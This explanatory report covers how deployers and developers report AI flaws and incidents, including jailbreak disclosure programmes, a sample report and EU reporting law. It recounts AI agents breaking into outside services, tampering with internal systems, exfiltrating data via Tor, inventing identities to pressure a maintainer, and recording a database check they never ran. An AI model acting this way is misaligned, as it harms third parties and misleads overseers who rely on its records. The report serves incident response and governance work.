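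A deployer that wants more than this needs to have it written into its agreement with the developer or reseller. The most useful terms would be a named contact for model behaviour and a deadline for a first reply from a person. The insurer would also benefit from a promise to preserve the relevant transcripts while an investigation is open, and from explicit permission to share its findings with regulators, suppliers and other affected firms. It has too little bargaining power to insist on all of these terms, but it can at least ask whether the reseller forwards reports about model behaviour to the developer. If the reseller doesn't, the developer may never see the insurer's report.

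### How developers treat jailbreak reports

Jailbreak researchers have tested these channels harder than any deployer has. Their findings are relevant to the insurer, which could also come across a jailbreak, for example in an employee's prompts or hidden in a claims document.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are especially worried about universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. They found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, where they have them. SpaceXAI's bounty refers people with model issues to a safety mailbox. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that mailbox a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated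 reply.

One unanswered email doesn't show how SpaceXAI treats every report. The essay also comes from people who find jailbreaks for a living and would gain from better-paid and more open programmes. However, Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and he describes uneven treatment even with those contacts. Developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee action. An insurer that has never reported a flaw shouldn't expect better treatment, although a paying customer may find it easier to reach someone.

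OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programmes can also be narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications for two months and covered one model in one product, Codex Desktop. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of the programme's biology questions.

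Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed, unless Anthropic consents to disclosure. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies. A deployer would have a similar problem. If the insurer's security engineer joined such a programme and submitted a jailbreak found in a claims document, the insurer might lose the right to warn other insurers about the document.

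Some secrecy is sensible, because a published method for getting weapons advice could do serious harm before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. But they would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. This seems better than indefinite silence, since a general description after a fix gives attackers little help.

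Google says it relies on in-product reports because problems with a model's content require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which don't suit a reward programme for individual bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's argument is stronger for the insurer's false notes, which may come from training and have no quick fix. But that is a reason not to pay for each report, and Google could still acknowledge reports and say what it did with them. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback button, they could label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but they couldn't describe the method behind a jailbreak and got no acknowledgement.

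### Anthropic's cyber programme and severity scale

After the US government's order on Fable 5, Anthropic opened a more permissive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay for them. Researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic's weapons programme is secretive by contrast, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. Another possible reason is that security researchers already had decades of practice in publishing flaws safely, while a leaked recipe for a pathogen can't be patched.

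Developers also grade the severity of the jailbreaks people send them, often using private criteria. They have an incentive to grade low, because a severe jailbreak is embarrassing. Anthropic is drafting a scoring scheme with other companies, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, that would make these grades easier to check. Its levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

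A grader scores the jailbreak on each of the scheme's four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic may then raise the level, for instance if no fix will be available soon, but can't lower it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools, it gets a 0 regardless of the other criteria.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. A deployer that keeps old severity scores in its risk register should therefore record their dates.

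Outsiders can use the scale to dispute a score, but Anthropic still scores reported jailbreaks of its own models. The scale also doesn't cover the insurer's false notes, because nobody bypassed a safeguard to produce them.

### FLARE-AI, step by step

FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, is meant to replace many reporting forms with one. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The number of fields ranged from 7 on one of OpenAI's forms to 53 on a form from MITRE, a US research organisation. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers told the researchers that they needed to know the model, its version and how the customer had accessed it, but of these details, most forms collected only the model's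 name.

The researchers then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted a long one. FLARE-AI's compromise is a form that adds questions only when earlier answers make them necessary.

It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the submission and directs the user to the proper authorities, since even possessing such evidence can be a crime. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which questions follow.

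The user next enters contact details, identifies the AI system, and describes the harm, the evidence and any plans to publish. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all on the longer path. It separates harm to individuals from harm to society, which suits the insurer's case. The insurer lost $14,400 to three duplicate payments in two weeks, which barely matters, but if 10,000 deployers had the same problem, they would lose $144 million in that time.

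At the end, the user downloads a report that both people and software can read. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the user's answers, such as the model's developer, a security coordinator and an incident database, and the user chooses among them. It doesn't keep a copy by default, so an insurer can also use it only to write a good report, then send the file without going through FLARE-AI.

For now, the insurer will probably have to do that. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in their launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that the demo could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it listed the recipients and produced a file to download. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to take part.

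One of its connections leads to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if warranted, contact all the affected developers and product makers. They can also give a flaw a public identification number so that every firm using the product can look it up. This would work well for a jailbreak that affects several models, but CERT/CC might decide that a skipped duplicate check is a quality problem outside its work.

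Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues list this as future work, along with better support for flaws that spread through a chain of suppliers like the one that provides the insurer's model. They also stress that the tool is for coordination and doesn't format reports for regulators, so submitting a report through it does not fulfill a legal duty to report.

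### A sample report for the insurer

The insurer answers "yes" to the first question because it has lost money. It also answers "yes" to the second, since a fraudster who found the weakness could attach 50 photographs to a claim and submit it twice. The rest of the report might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Required** | |
| Reporter | The insurer's IT security team, case 2026-118 |
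| System | Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock, used as an agent with access to a claims database |
| Type of flaw | The agent records a check that it did not run |
| Description | The agent's instructions require a search for earlier claims before it drafts a payment. In 23 cases it recorded a search with no results, but the database log contains no search. The log shows no failed attempts either. We found no instruction to skip the search |
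| Impact | Economic. Three duplicate payments, $14,400 in total |
| Date | Discovered 30 November 2026. First known case 17 November |
| **Optional** | |
| Session identifiers | Request numbers for all 23 cases, so that the developer can find its own records |
| How to reproduce | Run the attached made-up claim, which has 45 photographs. The agent skipped the search in 3 of 50 runs |
| Frequency | 23 in about 28,000 tasks since 16 November, all among some 400 claims with more than 40 photographs. Two in the previous two weeks, on an older model |
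| People affected | The insurer, and three policyholders who must return money |
| Location | United States |
| Evidence | Database log, action log and agent's instructions, with policyholders' details removed. We have kept the encrypted reasoning |
| Public disclosure | None so far. We will review this after the developer replies |

The made-up claim is the most valuable item because Anthropic's engineers can run it themselves, and it lets the insurer demonstrate the problem without sending anyone's medical records. The comparison with the earlier model is also useful, but the insurer should mention anything else it changed on 16 November, such as the agent's instructions, because that might be the cause.

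FLARE-AI also has a field for the underlying cause. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that outsiders could fill it in for a closed model, so the insurer should leave it blank. The insurer should also have a person check the whole report before sending it. Anthropic may close AI-written reports to its security bounty if they are theoretical or mistaken, and other developers' staff are unlikely to be more patient.

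When FLARE-AI suggests recipients, the insurer should select Anthropic but leave out public incident databases until it has removed the weakness, because publishing the report would show fraudsters how many photographs to attach.

### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

Developers already have a private way to warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the agreement led to concrete safety improvements in its first year, but gives no figures.

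An ordinary deployer cannot send or receive reports through this channel. The forum keeps it small because companies speak more openly when they trust the recipients and know that nobody will use the information to compete with them. For the same reason, members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum hopes to include other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments. It mainly plans to provide everyone else with safety tools and other resources.

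The insurer could still benefit indirectly, because if it reported a jailbreak to AWS, Amazon could share it with the other five members. But the insurer could not find out whether Amazon had done so, or whether another member had already seen the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which would at least show whether it is worth relying on.

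### Proposals for a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse would take a report from anyone, assess it and pass it to everyone who needs it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose one for jailbreaks. An independent organisation would check who is submitting, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix the jailbreak, after which the researcher could publish it and collect a reward from a fund the developers pay into. The organisation would also publish statistics on how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks, which developers now have little reason to publish themselves.

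Other proposals would cover more than jailbreaks. The Federation of American Scientists describes a voluntary hub for reporting confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm, including dangerous capabilities. The hub could accept reports of the insurer's false notes and of a blocked attempt to reach a supplier's server. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a bipartisan bill that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. The sponsors' announcement, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* (Office of Rep. Deborah Ross), describes a programme through which developers disclose flaws in their models. If NIST took only developers' reports, the insurer's evidence would reach the database only if Anthropic forwarded it.

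Confidentiality is an obvious objection, since few insurers want customers to read about their payment errors. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes letting contributors reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, as in the US system for confidential reports of aviation safety problems by pilots and others. This would hide a deployer's identity from the public and competitors, but less reliably from the developer, which needs the request numbers to find its records and can use them to identify the customer. Most deployers could probably accept that, because they would have to identify themselves anyway in a report sent directly to the developer.

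Liability is harder to deal with. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report, and an insurer's lawyers might advise against sending one. Staying silent protects the insurer less than it may seem to, because its logs and the policyholder's complaint exist either way. Still, a clearinghouse would get more reports if the law limited their use in court. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary scheme triggers formal reporting duties.

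The forum also warns that broad definitions of a reportable incident can make serious cases hard to find. Suppose 10,000 deployers each forward five tickets a month, and a first reading takes 20 minutes. The clearinghouse would need about 100 full-time staff to read them. If each deployer instead grouped its tickets by pattern and sent one report every three months, seven people could read them all. The workload therefore depends heavily on how well deployers sort their own tickets, and a form with fields for a count and a reproducible example would encourage them to sort.

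### Reporting a capability instead of a flaw

A clearinghouse for flaws is built on the assumption that someone can fix them, which isn't true of some dangerous capabilities. Suppose the insurer's coding agent, while repairing the claims portal, finds an unknown security hole in a widely used database program. The insurer can report the hole to the database's maker, who will patch it. But the agent's ability to find such holes is also worth reporting, and patching the database won't remove that ability. Restricting the agent won't help for long if other developers' models soon gain the same ability.

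*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a process for reporting AI capabilities that can serve both harmful and protective purposes. Whoever finds such a capability reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator passes important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies that can analyse the danger and prepare for it. In this example, an agency might warn banks and hospitals to patch faster. IAPS also wants developers to set up a way for independent researchers to report dual-use capabilities they discover.

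The objections to a clearinghouse also apply here, with some differences. Confidentiality matters more, because attackers could learn from a report what to try. Liability may matter less to a deployer, since discovering that a model is capable doesn't imply that the deployer did anything wrong. The number of reports could be a serious problem if every deployer reported each impressive thing its agent did. The coordinator could reduce that number by asking deployers to check the developer's latest system card and report only abilities it doesn't already cover.

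Deployers would probably send few useful reports of this kind and would gain more from receiving them. For example, an insurer that learned that models could now get through its type of egress proxy could replace the proxy before an attacker, or the insurer's own agent, got through.

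## Who noticed and who was told in the 2026 agent incidents

The insurer's plan gives its head of IT security two working days to tell the developer about a repeated false record. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly had to tell other organisations that its agents had entered their systems. In one case it did so about a day after finding the activity, and in another at least four weeks after. Finding the activity often took longer than reporting it, and outsiders sometimes noticed first.

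### Hugging Face, date by date

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a cyber evaluation they were taking. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The lock-out date comes from 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
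| 26 May | Around this date, a team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the research network. On-call staff let the evaluation continue | |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software server, and switch it off | |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | |
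| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the break-in | Agents break in over a weekend. Staff lock out the last of them on Monday |
| 16 July | | Announces that an autonomous agent attacked it, source unknown |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity by internal accounts | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and makes contact | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
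| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |
| 28 July | Reports that agents also used four accounts at four other services | |

Seven days passed between the lock-out and the moment anyone knew whose agents they were. For the last three, the two companies had already been in contact about the break-in. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.)

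OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection through shared details. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face recognised them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the outside storage account where OpenAI had found the files. The insurer could prepare for a similar call by keeping a list of the server names, addresses and accounts that its agent uses. If another company reported an attack, staff could search the list in minutes.

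OpenAI was also lucky. The alert on 19 July came from agents tampering with OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that tampering, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out about the attack.

OpenAI had missed better chances earlier, when staff dealt each time with the immediate technical problem. On 6 July, it reported a flaw in the software server to its maker, JFrog, only a day after finding the damage. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Staff apparently had no equally obvious place to report the agents' behaviour. The insurer would make the same mistake if it closed a ticket with "blocked by firewall, no loss".

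Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on these signals in August, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The decision on 27 June is easier to understand because the agents were taking a hacking test, where they can be expected to scan networks. Resuming the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had found two days earlier that agents controlled a server. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* also lists a New York Times report that two employees had warned top executives about security months earlier and that the executives ignored them.

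### How Hugging Face recognised an agent

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real security signals from daily noise, and it detected the intrusion when several of those signals fit together. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

The attacker worked through many short-lived computing environments and automatically moved its control channel between public web services. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour, in a later account quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. A simple script can also work that fast, so a better sign of an AI agent was probably that the attacker's tools resembled an agent framework built for security research.

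Hugging Face could not tell from any of this which model it was facing or who was running it. In its disclosure, it considered both a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model without safeguards. If the insurer's coding agent attacked a supplier, the supplier might likewise recognise that the attacker was an agent but not know that it belonged to an insurer.

Hugging Face had AI agents read the full log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had touched. It first tried frontier models through their developers' commercial interfaces. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Platformer, the developers were OpenAI and Anthropic.

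Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. It then took only hours to finish an analysis that would normally have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

The filters had worked as designed, and Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. But the attackers were working without such filters, so the filters hindered only the defender. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for vetted defenders. According to Platformer, frustration over the episode led Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations to form an alliance to share open security tools.

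Vetting takes time, so a firm that applies during a break-in has probably applied too late. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it, before they need it. The fallback in the insurer's register entry is a second supplier's model that summarises documents, and nobody has tested whether it will read an attack log. An insurer with a small security team may find it easier to hire an incident-response firm that already has a suitable model, and to ask for evidence that it does.

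### From four accounts to more than 100 organisations

When OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21 July, it called its findings preliminary. A week later it added the four accounts at other services to those findings. Its agents had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of affected services directly.

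When agents take over an application hosted on a cloud service, both the cloud company and the customer who runs the application need a warning. One of the agents' targets was an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was intact, and the agents had run commands only inside the customer's part of it. The insurer could be in that customer's position, and would then depend on its cloud company to forward the warning.

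OpenAI was slower to disclose activity that involved no break-in. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A moderator had noticed enough to start deleting pages. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters wrote about it, and that unnamed employees had known for weeks.

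Six independent investigations soon found that agents had used more than ten further websites, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). The activity did not amount to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that agents made almost 30 edits between May and July to one of the sites, a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. Researchers could reconstruct much of the activity from edit histories and public logs, without access to OpenAI.

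OpenAI admitted on 5 September that it had not disclosed the wiki episode, and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the framework's publication on 16 September and six more incidents.

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that, in the review behind the notices, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 high-end Nvidia processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems flagged possible cases, and human investigators then examined the evidence. Geo News' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that OpenAI expected the work to take months.

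The review turned up several kinds of activity:

- getting round access restrictions
- using credentials that someone had left exposed
- injecting commands into websites
- turning public pages into message boards.

OpenAI also notified an organisation when it could not tell whether the information its agents had read was meant to be public. A notice therefore doesn't prove that agents hacked the recipient or saw private data. This threshold is sensible, because only a website's owner knows which files should have been private. But it also produces notices of very different importance, so each one needs to state how serious the case is. Otherwise, security staff may give a real break-in the same priority as a stray forum post.

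OpenAI contacted Hugging Face directly. In the Medicare case, it emailed an inbox for messages from the public.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, publishes spending statistics through a web portal. Early on 19 June 2026 (still 18 June in the United States, the date some reports give), an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

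OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing earlier agent runs. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time. The agency's security staff first saw the email at 2.12 p.m. the next day. They spent 14 and 15 September confirming that the flaw existed, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the case nine days after the email, and the prime minister made it public on 24 September.

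Reports differ on where the email went. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, calls it a public inbox that staff checked once a day, which could suggest a general enquiries address. Information Age specifies an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. So OpenAI wrote to a security team, but it reported its own agent's use of a weakness through a channel meant for outsiders who think they have spotted one.

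The wording of the email had a similar problem. OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability", and staff treated it as a possible vulnerability that they had to confirm before raising the alarm. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but according to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least 29 more to send the email, and the Australian government took the last nine. The email sat unread for only a day and a half of that time, though the inbox attracted much of the attention.

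OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and an executive apologised again to a parliamentary committee in October, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

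The harm appears to have been small. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reported that the portal held non-sensitive statistics, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister's statement that no personal information was believed to have been accessed. But OpenAI knew about a way into a government server for about a month before the agency could start to fix it, and a criminal who found the same flaw during that month could have used it. Developers have a good reason to investigate before they accuse their own agents, but OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning about the flaw before it had the full account.

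OpenAI acted faster in its next Australian case. On 29 September, it discovered that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June and taken non-public historical data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI informed both the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review. Notifying both meant that the warning didn't depend on one inbox.

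The insurer could receive such an email itself, since its claims portal is on the internet. It could send a test message to its published security address on a Friday evening and see when someone reads it. It could also instruct staff to treat any message from an AI developer about its own agents as an incident from the start.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run of the evaluation and isolated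 the machines.

By then the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and experts, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, the agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into approving its code.

The volunteer refused. Another member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Both acted without help from AISI's monitoring, which staff had not designed to watch agents during a test. An agent that sent its data over an ordinary connection might well have gone unnoticed for longer.

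AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing anything. The two organisations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the GitHub users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. This took more work than notifying GitHub alone, but it reached the people the agent had tried to deceive. AISI is investigating the incident with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The cases compared

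| Case | First to notice | Signal | Time until the source was known | Recipients of the notice | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Related security alerts, sorted by AI | 7 days after the lock-out | Hugging Face, then the public | Direct contact, then a post |
| German wiki | Probably a moderator | Unwanted pages on a nearly dormant site | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | The public | Statement after press reports |
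| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Review of old agent runs | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for Services Australia | Services Australia | Email to a tip-off inbox |
| New South Wales website | OpenAI | The same review | About three months | State government and national cyber agency | Direct notice |
| AISI's test | AISI, though outsiders had doubts about the code | Data leaving through Tor | Within an hour of the alert | GitHub, its affected users and others | Direct contact, partly through GitHub |

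AISI's response looks far better than OpenAI's, but AISI had a much easier job. It had 122 runs to search, while OpenAI's review covered billions, and it knew at once whose agents were responsible because the alert came from its own test system. The fairer comparison is between their responses to the first alert, when AISI stopped everything and OpenAI let the evaluation continue.

Ordinary security monitoring alerted staff at Hugging Face, at AISI and finally at OpenAI on 19 July. They noticed odd network traffic or account activity, and learned only afterwards what the agents had been trying to do. The insurer can't read its hosted model's full reasoning, but it can watch for the same signals. But these signals would not reveal a false note in a claims file, because an agent that skips a database search produces less traffic than one that runs the search.

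### A customer's own agent

All these agents were in training or testing, often with safeguards switched off. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* describes the activity behind OpenAI's notices the same way. OpenAI says the guardrails on its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The incidents therefore can't show how often the insurer's agent would behave this way.

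Most of the affected organisations were also outsiders. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not deployed the agents that broke into their systems and had no logs of the agents' instructions. A separate entry in the AI Incident Database is a little closer to a customer's situation: OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances.

If the insurer's own agent misbehaved, the insurer could easily identify the source, because it would know which model it had bought and would have the action log. Getting the developer to explain the behaviour would be harder, and the 2026 incidents are a poor guide to how quickly that would happen. OpenAI put teams from across the company on the Hugging Face case after its own models had caused a public break-in. A customer with 23 false notes and $14,400 in duplicate payments is much less likely to get that kind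 of attention.

Such cases are also less likely to become public. Researchers found the wiki posts because the agents had left them on open websites, and the Australian documents came out because a senator asked for them. The insurer's evidence would be in a private claims database.

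## What the law requires developers and deployers to report

No law appears to require anyone to report the insurer's 23 false notes to an authority. The EU's incident rules mostly cover other kinds of AI system, and the US state laws on frontier models bind only the developers. Both also set their reporting thresholds at or near serious harm, far above three duplicate payments for roofs.

### EU duties on general-purpose models

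The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems people build on them. Anthropic has duties for Claude regardless of how its customers use it. The insurer's duties depend mainly on whether its own system is "high-risk", a legal category based on the system's purpose.

The EU AI Act's strictest model rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that the leading frontier models exceed. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the model rules, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

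The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

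| What the model led to, or probably led to | Days to send a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

The count of days starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission issued a matching form in November 2025. Developers have to describe the chain of events and the cause, and include any related near-misses that their monitoring found, though a near-miss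 alone doesn't require a report.

Commitment 9 also requires a signatory to look for incidents in sources such as the press and incident databases. The signatory must tell downstream firms and users how to report incidents, either to it or to the authorities. This helps the insurer find out where to report an incident, but it doesn't require the insurer to report one or the signatory to reply.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has since opened its own channel for downstream providers, along with a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. A firm that builds its own claims agent on Claude and runs it in the EU is probably a downstream provider, so it could use that channel if Anthropic didn't answer.

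### What OpenAI reported, and what it left out

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. It did not file a report on the German wiki, or on independent researchers' finding that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems case (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI answered that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a flaw.

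Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious" narrowly. That reading is easy to defend for the wiki, because thousands of unwanted posts on a nearly dormant site are a nuisance but probably not serious harm to property. The RubyGems case is harder for outsiders to judge because it depends on what the agents tried to do, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty covers models in testing, because the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews raised this question in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that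 future ones may not be. The agents in that case ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a second model that OpenAI had not released. If only the unreleased model had been involved, the argument for a duty to report would have been weaker, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in.

The AI Office can also ask questions without waiting for a report. It sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. By October it had questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It did so because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further round of questions in November about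 how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The answers go to the Commission, and the insurer has no right to see them.

### Documentation for companies that build on a model

The insurer does have a right to some information before anything goes wrong. Under Article 53, developers must give companies that build a model into their own systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum:

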